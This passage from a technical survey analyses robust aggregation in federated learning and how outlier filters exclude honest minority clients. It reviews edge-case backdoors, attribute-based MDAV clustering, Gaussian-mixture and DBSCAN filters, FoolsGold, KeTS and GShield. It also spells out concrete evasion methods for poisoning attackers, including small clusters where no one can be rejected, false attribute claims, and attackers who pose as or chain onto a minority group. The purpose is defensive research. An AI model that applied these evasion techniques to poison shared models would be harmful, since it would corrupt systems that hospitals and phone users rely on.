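The two clients in the example satisfy this with G = 0 and B = 1. Roughly, G measures how much the clients' gradients still differ once the model has converged, and B measures how unequal they are before then.

The theorem holds for any G above 0. An algorithm can guarantee an excess loss of at most ε only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

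| B | Share of attackers must be below | Most attackers among 30 clients | Smallest possible guarantee with 4 attackers, in units of G²/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 14 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 9 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 4 | 0.083 |

Attackers can corrupt what only a minority of clients know more easily than what all clients know, because they only have to match the number of honest clients with relevant data. Suppose three of ten hospitals treat children, four do not, and three are attackers who pretend to. One parameter matters only for children, and its best value is 1. The three real children's hospitals pull it towards 1, the attackers pull it towards 1,000, and the other four have no effect on it. The server receives three updates in each direction and has no basis for choosing between them, although only 30% of the clients are malicious. For the seven honest hospitals, B² is 4/3, which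 puts the limit on the share of malicious clients at exactly 30%.

Allouah and colleagues also tested four robust rules on handwritten digits, with ten honest clients who each held a single digit and up to nine attackers. All four rules failed once attackers made up more than about a quarter of the clients. This is consistent with the theorem, but part of the failure may be due to the rules themselves, because only a rule with the best possible κ can reach the limit of 1/(2 + B²), and the researchers knew of no such rule.

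In some problems, B need not be large. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, calculated the differences between clients' gradients from a statistical model of regression. Their counterpart of B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of new examples each client uses per round. With enough data per client, training can tolerate any share of attackers below one half, but more data does not remove the error caused by real differences between honest clients. Their analysis also assumes that the inputs vary in the same way at every honest client, so it does not cover the children's hospitals, where a feature varies at some clients and is absent at others.

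### Backdoors on rare inputs

Both theorems concern the average loss, which a backdoor may barely change. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, studied backdoors on "edge cases", natural inputs so rare that they hardly occur in the training or test data. In one of their five tasks, the model was learning to classify CIFAR-10, which includes planes but none from Southwest Airlines, and the attacker labelled pictures of Southwest planes "truck".

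Most clients have no such pictures, so their updates do not counteract the attacker's. Honest clients who hold the same rare pictures with the right labels could correct the model. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients a share of the rare examples, the backdoor became weaker in all five tasks, although it was still fairly strong when those clients held half of the examples. But these clients' updates also look unusual, because they train the model on examples that most clients lack. A lenient filter lets the attacker in, while one strict enough to stop the attacker is likely to exclude these clients too, and the model then loses both their knowledge and a natural protection against the backdoor.

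Wang and colleagues measured this by dividing the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients. The federation had 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Krum never selected an update from these ten honest clients. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them took part in the same round, so it accepted them much less often than other clients. This is the same effect as in the quartile example, where the server accepted a minority client only when others like it were present.

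In another experiment, 90 clients received similar shares of CIFAR-10 and all took part in every round. One honest client, client 0, also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from the airline WOW. For 50 rounds, the attacker trained on pictures of Southwest planes labelled "truck". Wang and colleagues measured fairness between clients by dividing the lowest accuracy on any client's data by the highest, so 1 means equal accuracy for all clients. With Krum as the defence, the backdoor failed, but the server also rejected client 0, the model did badly on WOW planes and the ratio was low. Without a defence, the ratio was higher, but the backdoor worked.

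Client 0 was an extreme case. An equal split of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives each client about 550, so more than half of client 0's pictures showed WOW planes. Krum also ignores most ordinary clients in each round, but they lose little because others hold similar pictures. Only client 0, however, could teach the model about WOW planes.

Defences that exclude nobody can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues added random noise to the combined model, the backdoor weakened, but accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell more than accuracy on ordinary images.

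The attacker in the 90-client experiment only mislabelled its data and made no attempt to hide. Attackers who also controlled their training, and kept their updates close to the current model, got past every defence that Wang and colleagues tested. Krum sometimes strengthened the attack by adopting the backdoored update and discarding all the honest ones. An honest client doesn't disguise its update, so a strict filter may penalise it more than a skilled attacker's.

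### Information that can separate the two cases

The argument assumes that the server has only the updates. Other information can help if it would differ between an honest client and an attacker, but each kind requires its own assumption.

Clients could declare attributes that explain their differences. If the fourth hospital says that it treats mostly elderly patients, the server can compare it with other hospitals that do. This works only if the attribute accounts for the difference, enough honest clients share it, and an attacker cannot declare it too.

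A server with some trustworthy data of its own could test whether an update makes the model better or worse. The data would have to include the rare cases, or an unusual honest client's update would look useless. Chen and colleagues note that servers do not always have such data, and that holding examples similar to the clients' records raises privacy concerns.

A client's history helps less than one might expect. Karimireddy and colleagues have each client send a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of only the latest one:

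mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ,

where gₜ is the new gradient. With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly ten rounds. It removes much of the random noise, so an honest client with ordinary data is less likely to look unusual by chance. But a hospital with different patients differs in every round, and so does an attacker who consistently pretends to be one. The theorem already covers attackers who keep up the pretence throughout training. A history of updates can expose a client that changes its behaviour, provided that it cannot return under a new name.

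Limits on fake identities rule out some malicious explanations. If at most two clients can be attackers and three send similar unusual updates, at least one of the three must be an honest client with unusual data, though the server can't identify which. Without a limit, a group of any size could be one person with many accounts. Xiang and colleagues make the usual assumption in this theory that at most f clients are malicious and none can impersonate another. That is plausible for a few hospitals with signed contracts but much less so for phones. Even with a limit, a group no larger than f could be entirely malicious, so the smallest minorities benefit least.

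### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems describe the worst case, which the server's operator may have good reason to think unlikely. Suppose nine out of ten hospitals that look like the fourth one are honest. The operator can then choose 134.5, which has an expected squared error of 2.25, compared with 6.25 at 132.5. If the hospital is lying, the squared error is 20.25. The nine-in-ten estimate may also become wrong once attackers learn that the operator trusts such hospitals.

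An attacker who can only alter data can still look like an unusual honest client, for example by adding 20 to every reading. Restricting attackers to altered data does limit other damage, though. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, studied how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Their guarantees were strictly worse against attackers who could send any update than against those who could only poison their data. This is partly because an attacker who sends arbitrary updates can watch the training and react, whereas a data poisoner must choose a dataset beforehand.

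A more flexible model can sometimes remove the conflict between honest clients. A single number cannot be both 130 and 150, but a model that uses a patient's age might fit all four hospitals. Every honest client's gradient then shrinks to zero as training proceeds, and an attacker who keeps pulling the model elsewhere becomes easy to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the true optimum in this situation. Their proof requires B² to be below 1/(60c · f/n), where c measures the quality of the robust rule. With 10% attackers and c = 1, B² must be below 0.17, while the limit of Allouah and colleagues would allow any B² below 8. A given system may therefore tolerate a much larger B² than the proof covers.

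Flexibility doesn't help if two hospitals give the same patient opposite labels. Wang and colleagues found that larger networks, which are more flexible, were also easier to backdoor, presumably because they have enough capacity to learn the attacker's rare examples without getting anything else wrong. Smaller networks resisted better but were less accurate at their main task.

Much of the conflict between the four hospitals comes from requiring them all to use the same model. If each hospital could adapt the shared model to its own patients, the fourth could use 150 and the others 130, and the server would not have to determine whether the fourth was honest.

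## Comparing clients only with others who declare similar attributes

Khandpur Singh and colleagues propose three methods for keeping honest minority clients in the federation. In the first, clients who consider themselves part of a minority publish characteristics such as sex, age and ethnicity, and the server compares each one's update only with those of clients who published similar characteristics. For example, a young Black woman's phone may send an update that is unusual among all phones but ordinary among those of other young Black women. If the update is unusual even in that group, there is more reason to suspect an attack.

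### The protocol

1. Each minority client publishes its attributes under a pseudonym.
2. The server sorts these clients into clusters of between k and 2k − 1 members with similar attributes, and publishes the clusters. Any client can repeat the calculation and check that its own cluster has at least k members.
3. The server applies the quartile filter separately in each cluster, measuring distances from that cluster's average. The filter's factor of 1.5 is an adjustable tolerance.
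4. Accepted updates keep their usual weights, and rejected ones get 0.

Suppose again that each update is a single number. Sixteen majority clients send the eight majority updates from the earlier example, with two clients sending each one, and these updates average 1.0. Four minority clients send 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and an attacker sends 5.0. If the server filters all 21 updates together, the average is 1.56 and the cut-off is a distance of 1.21 from it. The minority updates are between 1.24 and 1.54 away, so the server rejects all four along with the attacker's.

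Now suppose that the minority clients publish their attributes, the attacker claims the same ones, and k is 5. The five clients form one cluster with an average of 3.36. The honest clients are at most 0.56 from that average, and the attacker is 1.64 from it. The cut-off is 0.86, so the server rejects only the attacker.

### How MDAV forms the clusters

The clustering technique, microaggregation, comes from work on publishing statistics without exposing individuals. It groups similar records and replaces each record with its group's average. Khandpur Singh and colleagues use only the grouping step. They prefer it to ordinary clustering because it guarantees a minimum cluster size, and a server cannot recognise an outlier in a cluster that is too small.

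Their algorithm is MDAV (maximum distance to average vector). Suppose k is 3 and 20 clients publish only their ages, which are 18, 19, 21, 22, 24, 25, 27, 30, 31, 33, 36, 38, 41, 45, 47, 52, 58, 63, 70 and 74.

1. While at least 3k clients (here nine) have no cluster, the server computes their average attributes. The average age is 38.7.
2. It finds the client farthest from the average, who is 74.
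3. It finds the client farthest from that one, who is 18.
4. It groups each of these two clients with its k − 1 nearest neighbours. This gives the clusters {63, 70, 74} and {18, 19, 21}.
5. It sets those clients aside and starts again with the other 14. Their average is 36.4, the two extremes are 58 and 22, and the new clusters are {47, 52, 58} and {22, 24, 25}. Eight clients are left, so the loop ends.
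6. If between 2k and 3k − 1 clients are left (here six to eight), the server groups the one farthest from their average with its k − 1 nearest neighbours, and puts the rest in a final cluster. The average is now 35.1, so the last two clusters are {38, 41, 45} and {27, 30, 31, 33, 36}.
7. If fewer than 2k had been left, they would have formed a single cluster.

The result is five clusters of three and one of five. Every cluster that MDAV forms has exactly k members, except possibly the last.

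The fixed size sometimes separates similar clients. The 63-year-old is closer in age to the 58-year-old than to the others in the cluster {63, 70, 74}. *Multivariate Microaggregation of Set-Valued Data* criticises fixed-size clusters because they can mix dissimilar records, and proposes letting the size depend on the records. In a federation, a mixed cluster can bring back the original problem of comparing minority clients with dissimilar ones. If only two clients belong to a minority and k is 5, the server has to compare them with at least three clients outside it.

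The server must also decide how much each attribute counts. If it codes sex as 0 or 1 and measures age in years, a difference in sex counts the same as a one-year difference in age. *Ordinal, Continuous and Heterogeneous k-Anonymity Through Microaggregation* (Domingo-Ferrer and Torra, 2005) extends the technique to categories such as ethnicity, but someone still has to choose the scale. When many clients publish identical attributes, MDAV splits them arbitrarily into small clusters.

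Because the clusters in this design don't depend on the updates, an attacker cannot change the clusters by sending carefully chosen updates, although it can try to change them by publishing false attributes.

### Why a cluster of three never rejects anyone

With k = 3, most clusters have three members, and the published filter cannot reject any of them. Let their distances from the cluster's average be d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ d₃. Computing quartiles by linear interpolation, as in the earlier examples, gives

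Q₁ = (d₁ + d₂)/2, Q₃ = (d₂ + d₃)/2 and IQR = (d₃ − d₁)/2.

The server rejects the farthest client only if d₃ > Q₃ + 1.5 · IQR, which simplifies to

(d₃ − d₂)/2 > 0.75 (d₃ − d₁).

Since d₂ is at least d₁, the left side is at most 0.5 (d₃ − d₁), so the condition can never hold. By the same argument, the closest client can't be rejected. Some software instead sets Q₁ = d₁ and Q₃ = d₃ for three values, which puts all three within the limits.

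The size of the attack makes no difference. If two honest clients send 2.9 and 3.0 and an attacker sends 5,000, the attacker's update is 3,331 from the average, which is within the cut-off of 3,748. A larger update moves the average but also widens the interquartile range, which raises the cut-off. The filter could reject a client in a cluster of three only if the tolerance were below 1.

In the example with 20 ages, the filter therefore cannot reject 15 of the clients, whatever they send. If the number of clients is a multiple of three, every cluster has three members and the filter cannot reject any client.

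Khandpur Singh and colleagues warn that k must be large enough for outliers to stand out within a group of k clients. By that standard, k = 3 is too small with a tolerance of 1.5, but they tested k = 1, 3 and 5 and reported the best results for 3. They treat k = 1 as no clustering, with one filter for all clients. Taken literally, k = 1 would put each client in its own cluster, where its update is the average, so the server would always accept it.

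### What larger clusters can do

In a cluster of four, the filter can reject one attacker if the other three updates are close together, but the cluster needs five members if the server computes quartiles as the medians of the lower and upper halves. Two attackers can both pass by sending the same value. If three honest clients send 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 and two attackers both send 5.0, the attackers are each 1.2 from the average and the cut-off is 1.8, so both pass. They would also pass if they both sent 5,000, because the third quartile in a cluster of five is the fourth-smallest distance, which belongs to an attacker.

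Outliers in a small sample can hide one another, which statisticians call masking. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) analyses masking for z-scores, a different outlier test from the quartile filter, and gives the example of an administrator who overlooks several underperforming disks in a small array. With a quartile filter that uses linear interpolation, the server can reject *a* attackers who all send the same update only if the cluster has at least 4*a* members.

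Small clusters also produce many false alarms once they are large enough to reject anyone. In *How Significant Is A Boxplot Outlier?*, Dawson (2011) applied the same rule to uncontaminated random samples from a normal distribution, using 10,000 samples for each of several sizes. The next table combines those results with the limits derived above. The last column divides the share of samples with any flagged value by the sample size. This gives a minimum rate per member, because some samples had more than one flagged value.

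| Members | Most identical attackers the filter can reject | Clean samples with a flagged value | Minimum false-alarm rate per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 34% | 6.8% |
| 9 | 2 | 31% | 3.4% |
| 13 | 3 | 30% | 2.3% |
| 21 | 5 | 32% | 1.5% |

The row for three members follows from the derivation, and the false-alarm figures in the other rows come from Dawson. Distances between updates and their average are neither normally distributed nor independent, so the rates in a real federation will differ. But quartiles estimated from a handful of values are unreliable whatever the distribution. In a small cluster, several members can by chance be almost the same distance from the average, which makes the interquartile range very narrow.

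This could defeat the purpose of the method. Khandpur Singh and colleagues do not explain how the server filters the majority, but it seems to treat them as one large group. Honest minority clients in clusters of five could then have a higher false-alarm rate than majority clients with equally consistent updates, which would violate acceptance fairness.

The filter's lower limit can also cause false alarms. If five clients' distances from the average are 2, 10, 10.2, 10.4 and 10.5, the lower limit is 9.4, so the server rejects the client at 2 even though its update is the most typical.

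A wider tolerance would reduce false alarms. In *When Tukey meets Chauvenet*, Lin, Zhang and Tong (2025) criticise the fixed value of 1.5 because it ignores sample size, and they review several adjusted versions. One formula they reproduce keeps the chance of any false alarm in a clean, normally distributed sample at 5%. It gives a tolerance of about 3.4 for nine values and 2.5 for 21. The smallest clusters would need the widest tolerances, which would let attackers deviate further without being flagged.

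Larger clusters improve both error rates, but they require more clients who really are alike. In the federation of four hospitals from the blood-pressure example, k = 3 puts all four into one cluster, so the server drops the fourth hospital just as the ordinary filter did. Setting k = 2 produces two clusters of two. Both members of a pair are equally far from their average, so the server accepts all four hospitals. The method therefore seems better suited to large federations of phones than to small groups of institutions.

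### Do the attributes explain the updates?

Khandpur Singh and colleagues acknowledge an implicit assumption that clients with minority data have minority attributes themselves. This is plausible for a phone that trains on its owner's messages, but less so for a doctor's computer that trains on patients' records. A hospital has no sex or ethnicity, but it could declare the make-up of its patient population, such as the patients' average age.

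Even accurate attributes may not account for the difference. If the fourth hospital's readings are high because its equipment measures differently, no demographic attribute will put it with hospitals that have the same equipment.

People with the same attributes can also have very different data. Two young women of the same ethnicity may write messages in different languages and so send very different updates to a keyboard model. The server could then reject updates from whichever woman belonged to the cluster's smaller language group. Demographic clustering helps only to the extent that members of a group are similar in what the model is learning.

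### False declarations

Clients can verify that the server clustered the published attributes correctly, but nobody verifies the attributes themselves, so an attacker can claim whatever is most useful. Since the attributes are public and MDAV uses randomness only to break ties, an attacker who publishes last can calculate which cluster each possible claim would put it in. With k = 3, it would look for a cluster of three.

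Attacking a larger cluster takes several attackers, but not necessarily k of them. Two who send the same update are enough in any cluster of five, six or seven. If k attackers claim the same rare combination of attributes, they can get a cluster to themselves, and if they all send the same update, every distance is 0 and the server accepts them all. Khandpur Singh and colleagues partly anticipate this and want k to be large enough that even a substantial fraction of k clients is unlikely to collude, but a person who can register many fake phones could still fill a cluster.

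Attackers can also use false attributes to exclude an honest client. Suppose k is 4 and three attackers claim the same attributes as one isolated minority client. The attackers send identical updates, and the minority client's update differs from theirs by 1. Each attacker's update is then 0.25 from the average, while the minority client's is 0.75 from it. The cut-off is 0.56, so the server rejects the only honest member of the cluster.

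A trusted authority could certify the attributes, or a hospital could cite official statistics on its patients. That would make false claims harder, but it would also link the pseudonym to a known person or institution, at least for whoever issued the certificate.

If the server uses the weights nᵤ/n, it also has to trust the number of records each client reports. The filter only counts clients, but an attacker who passes it can gain influence by reporting more records than it has.

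### One model or one for each cluster

Khandpur Singh and colleagues give two different descriptions of what happens after clustering. In the introduction, they train a separate model for each cluster and then average the models, weighting each by cluster size. In the protocol, they only set the weights of individual updates in one shared model.

If the server merges the clusters every round and rejects nobody, the two procedures give the same result with equal client weights. They can differ after a rejection. In the example with 21 clients, the protocol gives each accepted update a weight of 1/21 and does not redistribute the rejected attacker's share, so the model moves by 1.32. Averaging each cluster separately and weighting by size moves it by 1.46 if the attacker still counts towards its cluster's size, and by 1.39, the honest average, if it does not.

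Training the clusters separately for many rounds before merging them could change the result much more, because each model would adapt to its own group. But under both descriptions the result is a single shared model, so the fourth hospital could not keep an estimate of 150 while the others use 130.

### The privacy cost

Microaggregation usually replaces records with group averages, which makes individuals harder to identify, as Khandpur Singh explains in the 2023 doctoral thesis *Fairness and Robustness in Machine Learning*. For a cluster of ages {63, 70, 74}, a statistical office would publish the average, 69, three times. In the federated protocol, however, clients publish their exact attributes before the clusters are formed, and the server never averages them. Checking that each cluster has at least k members therefore provides no anonymity.

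That leaves the pseudonym as the only protection. It may work reasonably well among thousands of phones if many owners share the same combination of attributes. In a small federation, or for somebody with a rare combination, the attributes alone may identify the client. The server also has to know which pseudonym sent each update to filter by cluster, so it can combine what a client declares with what its updates reveal.

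Clients' updates can reveal confidential information even under secure aggregation, a technique that shows the server only the sum of the updates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that an observer who followed the protocol faithfully could often attribute such information to a particular client. The clustering method exposes more to the server, which needs each individual update to measure its distance from the average.

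Keeping a separate model for each cluster would add the risk of membership inference, in which an attacker with access to a model tries to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) examined a system in which groups of clients have their own models and clients can consider this risk when choosing one. The majority's model carried a lower risk, so some minority clients moved to it when they would lose little accuracy, which left the minority group with fewer members.

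The loss of privacy also falls unequally. In the protocol as described, only minority clients publish attributes, so publishing any attribute marks a client as belonging to a minority. A client that withholds its ethnicity or sexual orientation stays in the general pool, where the filter may reject it. Khandpur Singh and colleagues list sexuality among the confidential data that make centralised storage risky, yet they suggest sexual orientation as one of the attributes to publish. If every client had to declare attributes, the act of declaring would no longer single anyone out, but more people would have to give up private information.

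A trusted intermediary could reduce the exposure by collecting the attributes, running MDAV and telling the server only which pseudonyms belong together, which is all the server needs to run the filter. Other defences do not collect attributes at all. *FedVal*, by Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, is designed to address both poisoning and group bias without asking clients for any additional information.

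## Finding several groups among the updates

Khandpur Singh and colleagues propose two other methods, in which clients declare nothing. The server looks for groups among the updates and treats an unusual group as a minority and an isolated update as an attack. In their tests, both methods rejected fewer honest minority updates than a single quartile filter.

Grouping the updates can also find minorities that share no demographic attribute. But attackers choose their own updates, so they can join a group or create one.

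### Fitting a mixture of bell curves

A Gaussian mixture model treats the updates as if each came from one of K bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. One of these components might describe the majority and another a minority. Component k has a weight πₖ, which is its share of the updates, a mean μₖ, and a covariance matrix Cₖ, which describes how far its updates spread in each direction. The log-likelihood of client u's update is

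ℓᵤ = log Σₖ πₖ N(Δᵤ; μₖ, Cₖ),

where, for a model with d parameters,

N(Δ; μ, C) = (2π)^(−d/2) · |C|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (Δ − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (Δ − μ)).

The server doesn't know which component produced which update, so in every round it fits the model with a loop called expectation-maximisation:

1. It chooses K and starting values for the weights, means and covariances.
2. For each update, it calculates the probability that each component produced it: rᵤₖ = πₖ N(Δᵤ; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(Δᵤ; μⱼ, Cⱼ).
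3. It uses these probabilities to recalculate the components. The new πₖ is the average of rᵤₖ over all clients, and the new μₖ and Cₖ are the mean and covariance of the updates, with each update weighted by rᵤₖ.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the total log-likelihood stops rising.
5. It rejects every update whose ℓᵤ is below a threshold τ and gives the others their usual weights.

Khandpur Singh and colleagues set K to 3 and τ to −20,000.

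Suppose each update is a single number. The eight majority clients send the same updates as before, between 0.8 and 1.2, three minority clients send 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and an attacker sends 5.0. With K = 2, one component fits the majority, and the other fits the minority and the attacker together, with a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 0.755. The majority's log-likelihoods are all above −0.6, the minority's are about −2, and the attacker's is −3.4. A threshold of −3 therefore rejects only the attacker.

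With K = 3, the third component fits the attacker alone. Its variance would be zero and its likelihood infinite, so software adds a small constant to every variance. In scikit-learn, the library that Khandpur Singh and colleagues used, this constant is one millionth by default. The attacker then gets a log-likelihood of about 3.5, the highest of the twelve clients, so any threshold that rejects it also rejects the other eleven.

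The server therefore has to guess how many honest groups there are. Khandpur Singh and colleagues suggest varying K until the results are useful. They also used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. In this example, three components score better than two on that criterion, so the server accepts the attacker's updates.

### Fifty updates and thousands of parameters

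Neural networks make the problem much harder. A small network with 14 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,185 parameters. Khandpur Singh and colleagues gave each component a full covariance matrix, which for this network would have about 13.4 million separate entries. In two of their three tests, the server had only 50 updates to estimate the entries from.

Fifty updates can differ from their average in at most 49 independent directions. The estimated variance is zero in all other directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula for N can't be computed. Adding a small constant to each variance makes it computable, but the result in thousands of directions then depends on the constant instead of the data.

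The matrix doesn't help to find outliers even in the 49 directions where the updates do vary. Take n updates with at least n − 1 parameters, and let μ and C be their average and covariance. Barring exact coincidences, such as three updates lying on one line, every one of them satisfies

(Δᵤ − μ)ᵀ C⁺ (Δᵤ − μ) = n − 1,

where C⁺ is the inverse of C within the directions in which the updates vary. By this measure, all n updates are equally far from the centre. For example, if two honest clients send (0, 0) and (1, 0) and an attacker sends (0, 100), all three have a value of 2. They would still have a value of 2 if the attacker sent (0, 100,000), because the fitted bell curve stretches to include it. The same thing happens within each component of a mixture, so the server can hardly reject one member without rejecting the rest.

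A fixed threshold also becomes more lenient as training converges and updates shrink, because the log-likelihood adds up thousands of terms. Suppose the 5,185 parameters vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary update scores about −7,400, and the server rejects an update once it is 2.4 times as far from the centre as an ordinary one. If the standard deviation is 0.01, an ordinary update scores about +16,500 and the limit rises to 3.9 times.

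It is hard to tell what the mixture model did in the published tests, because Khandpur Singh and colleagues list means of 0 and 2 and variances of 1 and 4 among their settings, although the fitting loop is supposed to estimate the means and variances. A workable version would have to ignore correlations between parameters or first reduce each update to a few numbers.

### Looking for dense regions with DBSCAN

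DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) doesn't need to know the number of groups or assume that they are bell-shaped. It has two settings, a radius Eps and a minimum count MinPts, and sorts the updates into three kinds:

- A core point has at least MinPts updates within a distance of Eps, counting itself.
- A border point has fewer, but lies within Eps of a core point.
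- A noise point is neither.

Core points within Eps of each other belong to the same cluster, and border points join the cluster of a nearby core point. The server rejects the noise points and accepts all the others, however many clusters they form.

Suppose the model has two parameters, Eps is 0.5 and MinPts is 5. Nine majority clients send updates on a square grid around (0, 0), spaced 0.2 apart. Five minority clients send (3, 0), (3.3, 0), (2.7, 0), (3, 0.3) and (3, −0.3), and an attacker sends (0, 3).

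All nine majority updates are core points. In the minority, the update at (3, 0) is a core point because all five minority updates, including itself, are within 0.3 of it. The update at (3.3, 0) has only four within 0.5, again including itself, because (2.7, 0) is 0.6 away. It is still close enough to (3, 0) to be a border point, as are the other three for the same reason. The attacker has no neighbours, so the server rejects it and accepts all 14 honest clients. A quartile filter would have accepted the attacker too, because its distance from the average is 2.97, below the cut-off of 3.50.

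The server only narrowly accepts the minority group. If any one of its five clients misses a round, no core point is left and the server rejects the other four. If each client takes part in 90% of rounds, all five are present in only 59% of rounds. The server would also reject all five if their updates were twice as spread out, even if the clients had just as much in common.

Lowering MinPts or raising Eps protects smaller and looser minorities, but also makes it easier for attackers to pass. Khandpur Singh and colleagues tried Eps values of 0.5, 3 and 5 and MinPts values from 5 to 34. One test with MinPts at 34 had 30 majority clients, 19 minority clients and one attacker. Neither honest group had enough clients to form a cluster by itself, so clients could pass only if Eps was large enough to mix the groups.

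### Attackers who pose as a minority

The next table adds different attackers to the 14 honest updates in the plane example.

| Attackers' updates | Result |
|---|---|
| One at (0, 3) | Rejected |
| Four at (0, 3) | Rejected, because each has only four updates within Eps |
| Five at (0, 3) | Accepted as a cluster of their own |
| Five at (0, 3,000) | Accepted as a cluster of their own |
| One at (3.75, 0) | Accepted as part of the minority |
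| One at (4.2, 0) | Rejected |
| Three at (3.75, 0) and one at (4.2, 0) | All accepted as part of the minority |

Four attackers at (0, 3) fail to form a group only because MinPts is 5. If the server lowered it to 4 so that the minority would still count as a group when one member was absent, the attackers would count as one too. A setting that protects any honest group of four also admits four attackers who send similar updates.

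DBSCAN places no limit on how far away a cluster may be. The five attackers at (0, 3,000) would move the second parameter's average across all accepted updates from the honest average of 0 to 789. Most of the robust rules described earlier would easily stop such an attack, but with DBSCAN the server needs a separate limit on the size of updates.

Attackers can also join a group of honest clients by placing their updates close to an honest one. The attacker at (3.75, 0) is the fifth update within 0.5 of the honest client at (3.3, 0), which makes that client a core point and the attacker a border point. If three attackers sit at (3.75, 0), a fourth at (4.2, 0) can join the group too, which it could not have done alone. More attackers could extend the chain further.

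Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) note in *XFED* that an attacker can run many fake clients on emulators at low cost, although client verification may expose them. They put the share of clients needed for a successful poisoning attack at around 20%, which would mean 200,000 devices in a federation of a million. But an attacker needs only MinPts clients to pass as a minority under DBSCAN. If MinPts is five, those clients could noticeably move an average over a million clients only if their updates were enormous.

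Attackers may not have to communicate with each other. Mouri and colleagues describe malware that gives every infected device the same aim. Each device then works out its own malicious update from its data and the shared models it has received. With 20% of clients malicious, the stronger version of this attack lowered accuracy by between 44 and 79 percentage points under FLAME, a defence that clusters updates by density. Most of these tests used i.i.d. data, so FLAME failed even when clients were not diverse.

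### When similarity is suspicious

FoolsGold, an older defence against fake clients, makes the opposite assumption. Attackers who share a goal should send similar updates, while honest clients with different data should not. The server compares clients by cosine similarity,

cos(Δᵤ, Δᵥ) = Δᵤ · Δᵥ / (‖Δᵤ‖ ‖Δᵥ‖),

which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. FoolsGold applies this to the clients' past updates and reduces the influence of clients that are too alike.

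This assumption harms honest clients with similar data. Awan, Luo and Li found in *CONTRA* that FoolsGold worked well when clients' data differed, but could penalise honest clients and substantially reduce accuracy when the data were i.i.d. A minority with similar updates faces the same danger. In the plane example, the minority's updates have cosine similarities of at least 0.98 with one another, so DBSCAN accepts these clients but FoolsGold would reduce their influence. Hospitals that serve the same city, or phones whose owners write in the same rare language, could be in this position.

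However, FoolsGold suits an honest client that resembles nobody else, such as the fourth hospital in the blood-pressure example. DBSCAN would treat that hospital as noise, whereas FoolsGold should not penalise it. But FoolsGold should not penalise a lone attacker either. In tests by Mouri and colleagues, it did poorly against a few attackers, improved as their number grew and then became worse again. With 20% malicious clients, accuracy fell by 5 to 56 points, depending on the dataset.

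CONTRA also uses cosine similarity to judge each client's credibility, and adds a reputation that rises or falls with the client's record over many rounds. Awan and colleagues report that it reduced the success rate of attacks by 70% compared with a leading earlier defence, and halved the loss of model performance. A reputation can smooth out chance similarities in a single round, but members of a real minority are likely to resemble one another in every round. They also assume that every honest client has examples of every class, which excludes the most unusual clients.

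They also tested a defence that compresses updates with principal component analysis and then clusters them. It could not separate attackers from honest clients on non-i.i.d. data. They suggest that honest updates diverge from one another in most rounds if the data differ enough. In that case, a method that looks for minority groups would find few.

### Comparing a client with its own past

Three detectors from 2025 and 2026 were designed for non-i.i.d. data. All three papers report how well the final model worked, but none reports how often its detector rejected honest clients.

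Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, avoid comparing clients with one another. An honest client keeps training on the same data, so its updates should change little between rounds, while those of an attacker who recalculates the most damaging update each time may change a lot. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. After each round, the server subtracts 0.1 times

(1 − cosine similarity) + distance,

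where both terms compare the client's new update with its previous one. If the similarity is negative, the score drops to zero at once, and the client can never return.

For example, a steady client with a similarity of 0.95 and a distance of 0.1 loses 0.015 from its score each round, which leaves it with 0.25 after 50 rounds. An erratic client with a similarity of 0.2 and a distance of 1 loses 0.18 each round and reaches zero after six. The server can exclude clients before their scores reach zero. In each round, it fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, finds the last dip before 1, and uses only the clients above that dip.

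The tests had 100 clients, 20 of them attackers. As in many such experiments, the researchers divided the classes unevenly among the clients using a Dirichlet distribution, here with a parameter of 0.5. A smaller parameter makes the clients' data differ more. Under six attacks, accuracy stayed above 82% on handwritten digits and above 60% on pictures of clothing. Plain averaging without attackers reached 83.8% and 61.3%.

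KeTS should suit the fourth hospital, whose updates are unusual but steady. But it would also accept a hospital that adds 20 to every reading, because that hospital's updates are just as steady. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method would treat label flipping as benign, and suggest combining the method with the median or the trimmed mean, which would bring back the harm those rules do to minority clients.

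KeTS may also expel honest clients whose data change. In one test, attackers began by poisoning and then switched to honest training, and KeTS expelled them because their updates suddenly changed direction. A hospital that replaced its equipment might be expelled for the same reason. Convergence may be another problem, because once a model fits a client's data, random noise can reverse the direction of the client's updates from one round to the next. The tests hardly cover this case, since simple networks usually reach at least 98% accuracy on these digits.

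### Learning what is normal before an attack

GShield, by Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), begins with 5, 10 or 15 "safe rounds" in which it assumes that nobody attacks. In each of these rounds, the server calculates how similar the clients' updates are in the last layer of the network, divides the clients into two clusters and keeps only the larger, denser one. It then fits a single bell curve to the similarity scores of the clients it kept. In later rounds, it accepts a client if

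|score − μ| / σ ≤ z,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from the safe rounds and z is a fixed limit.

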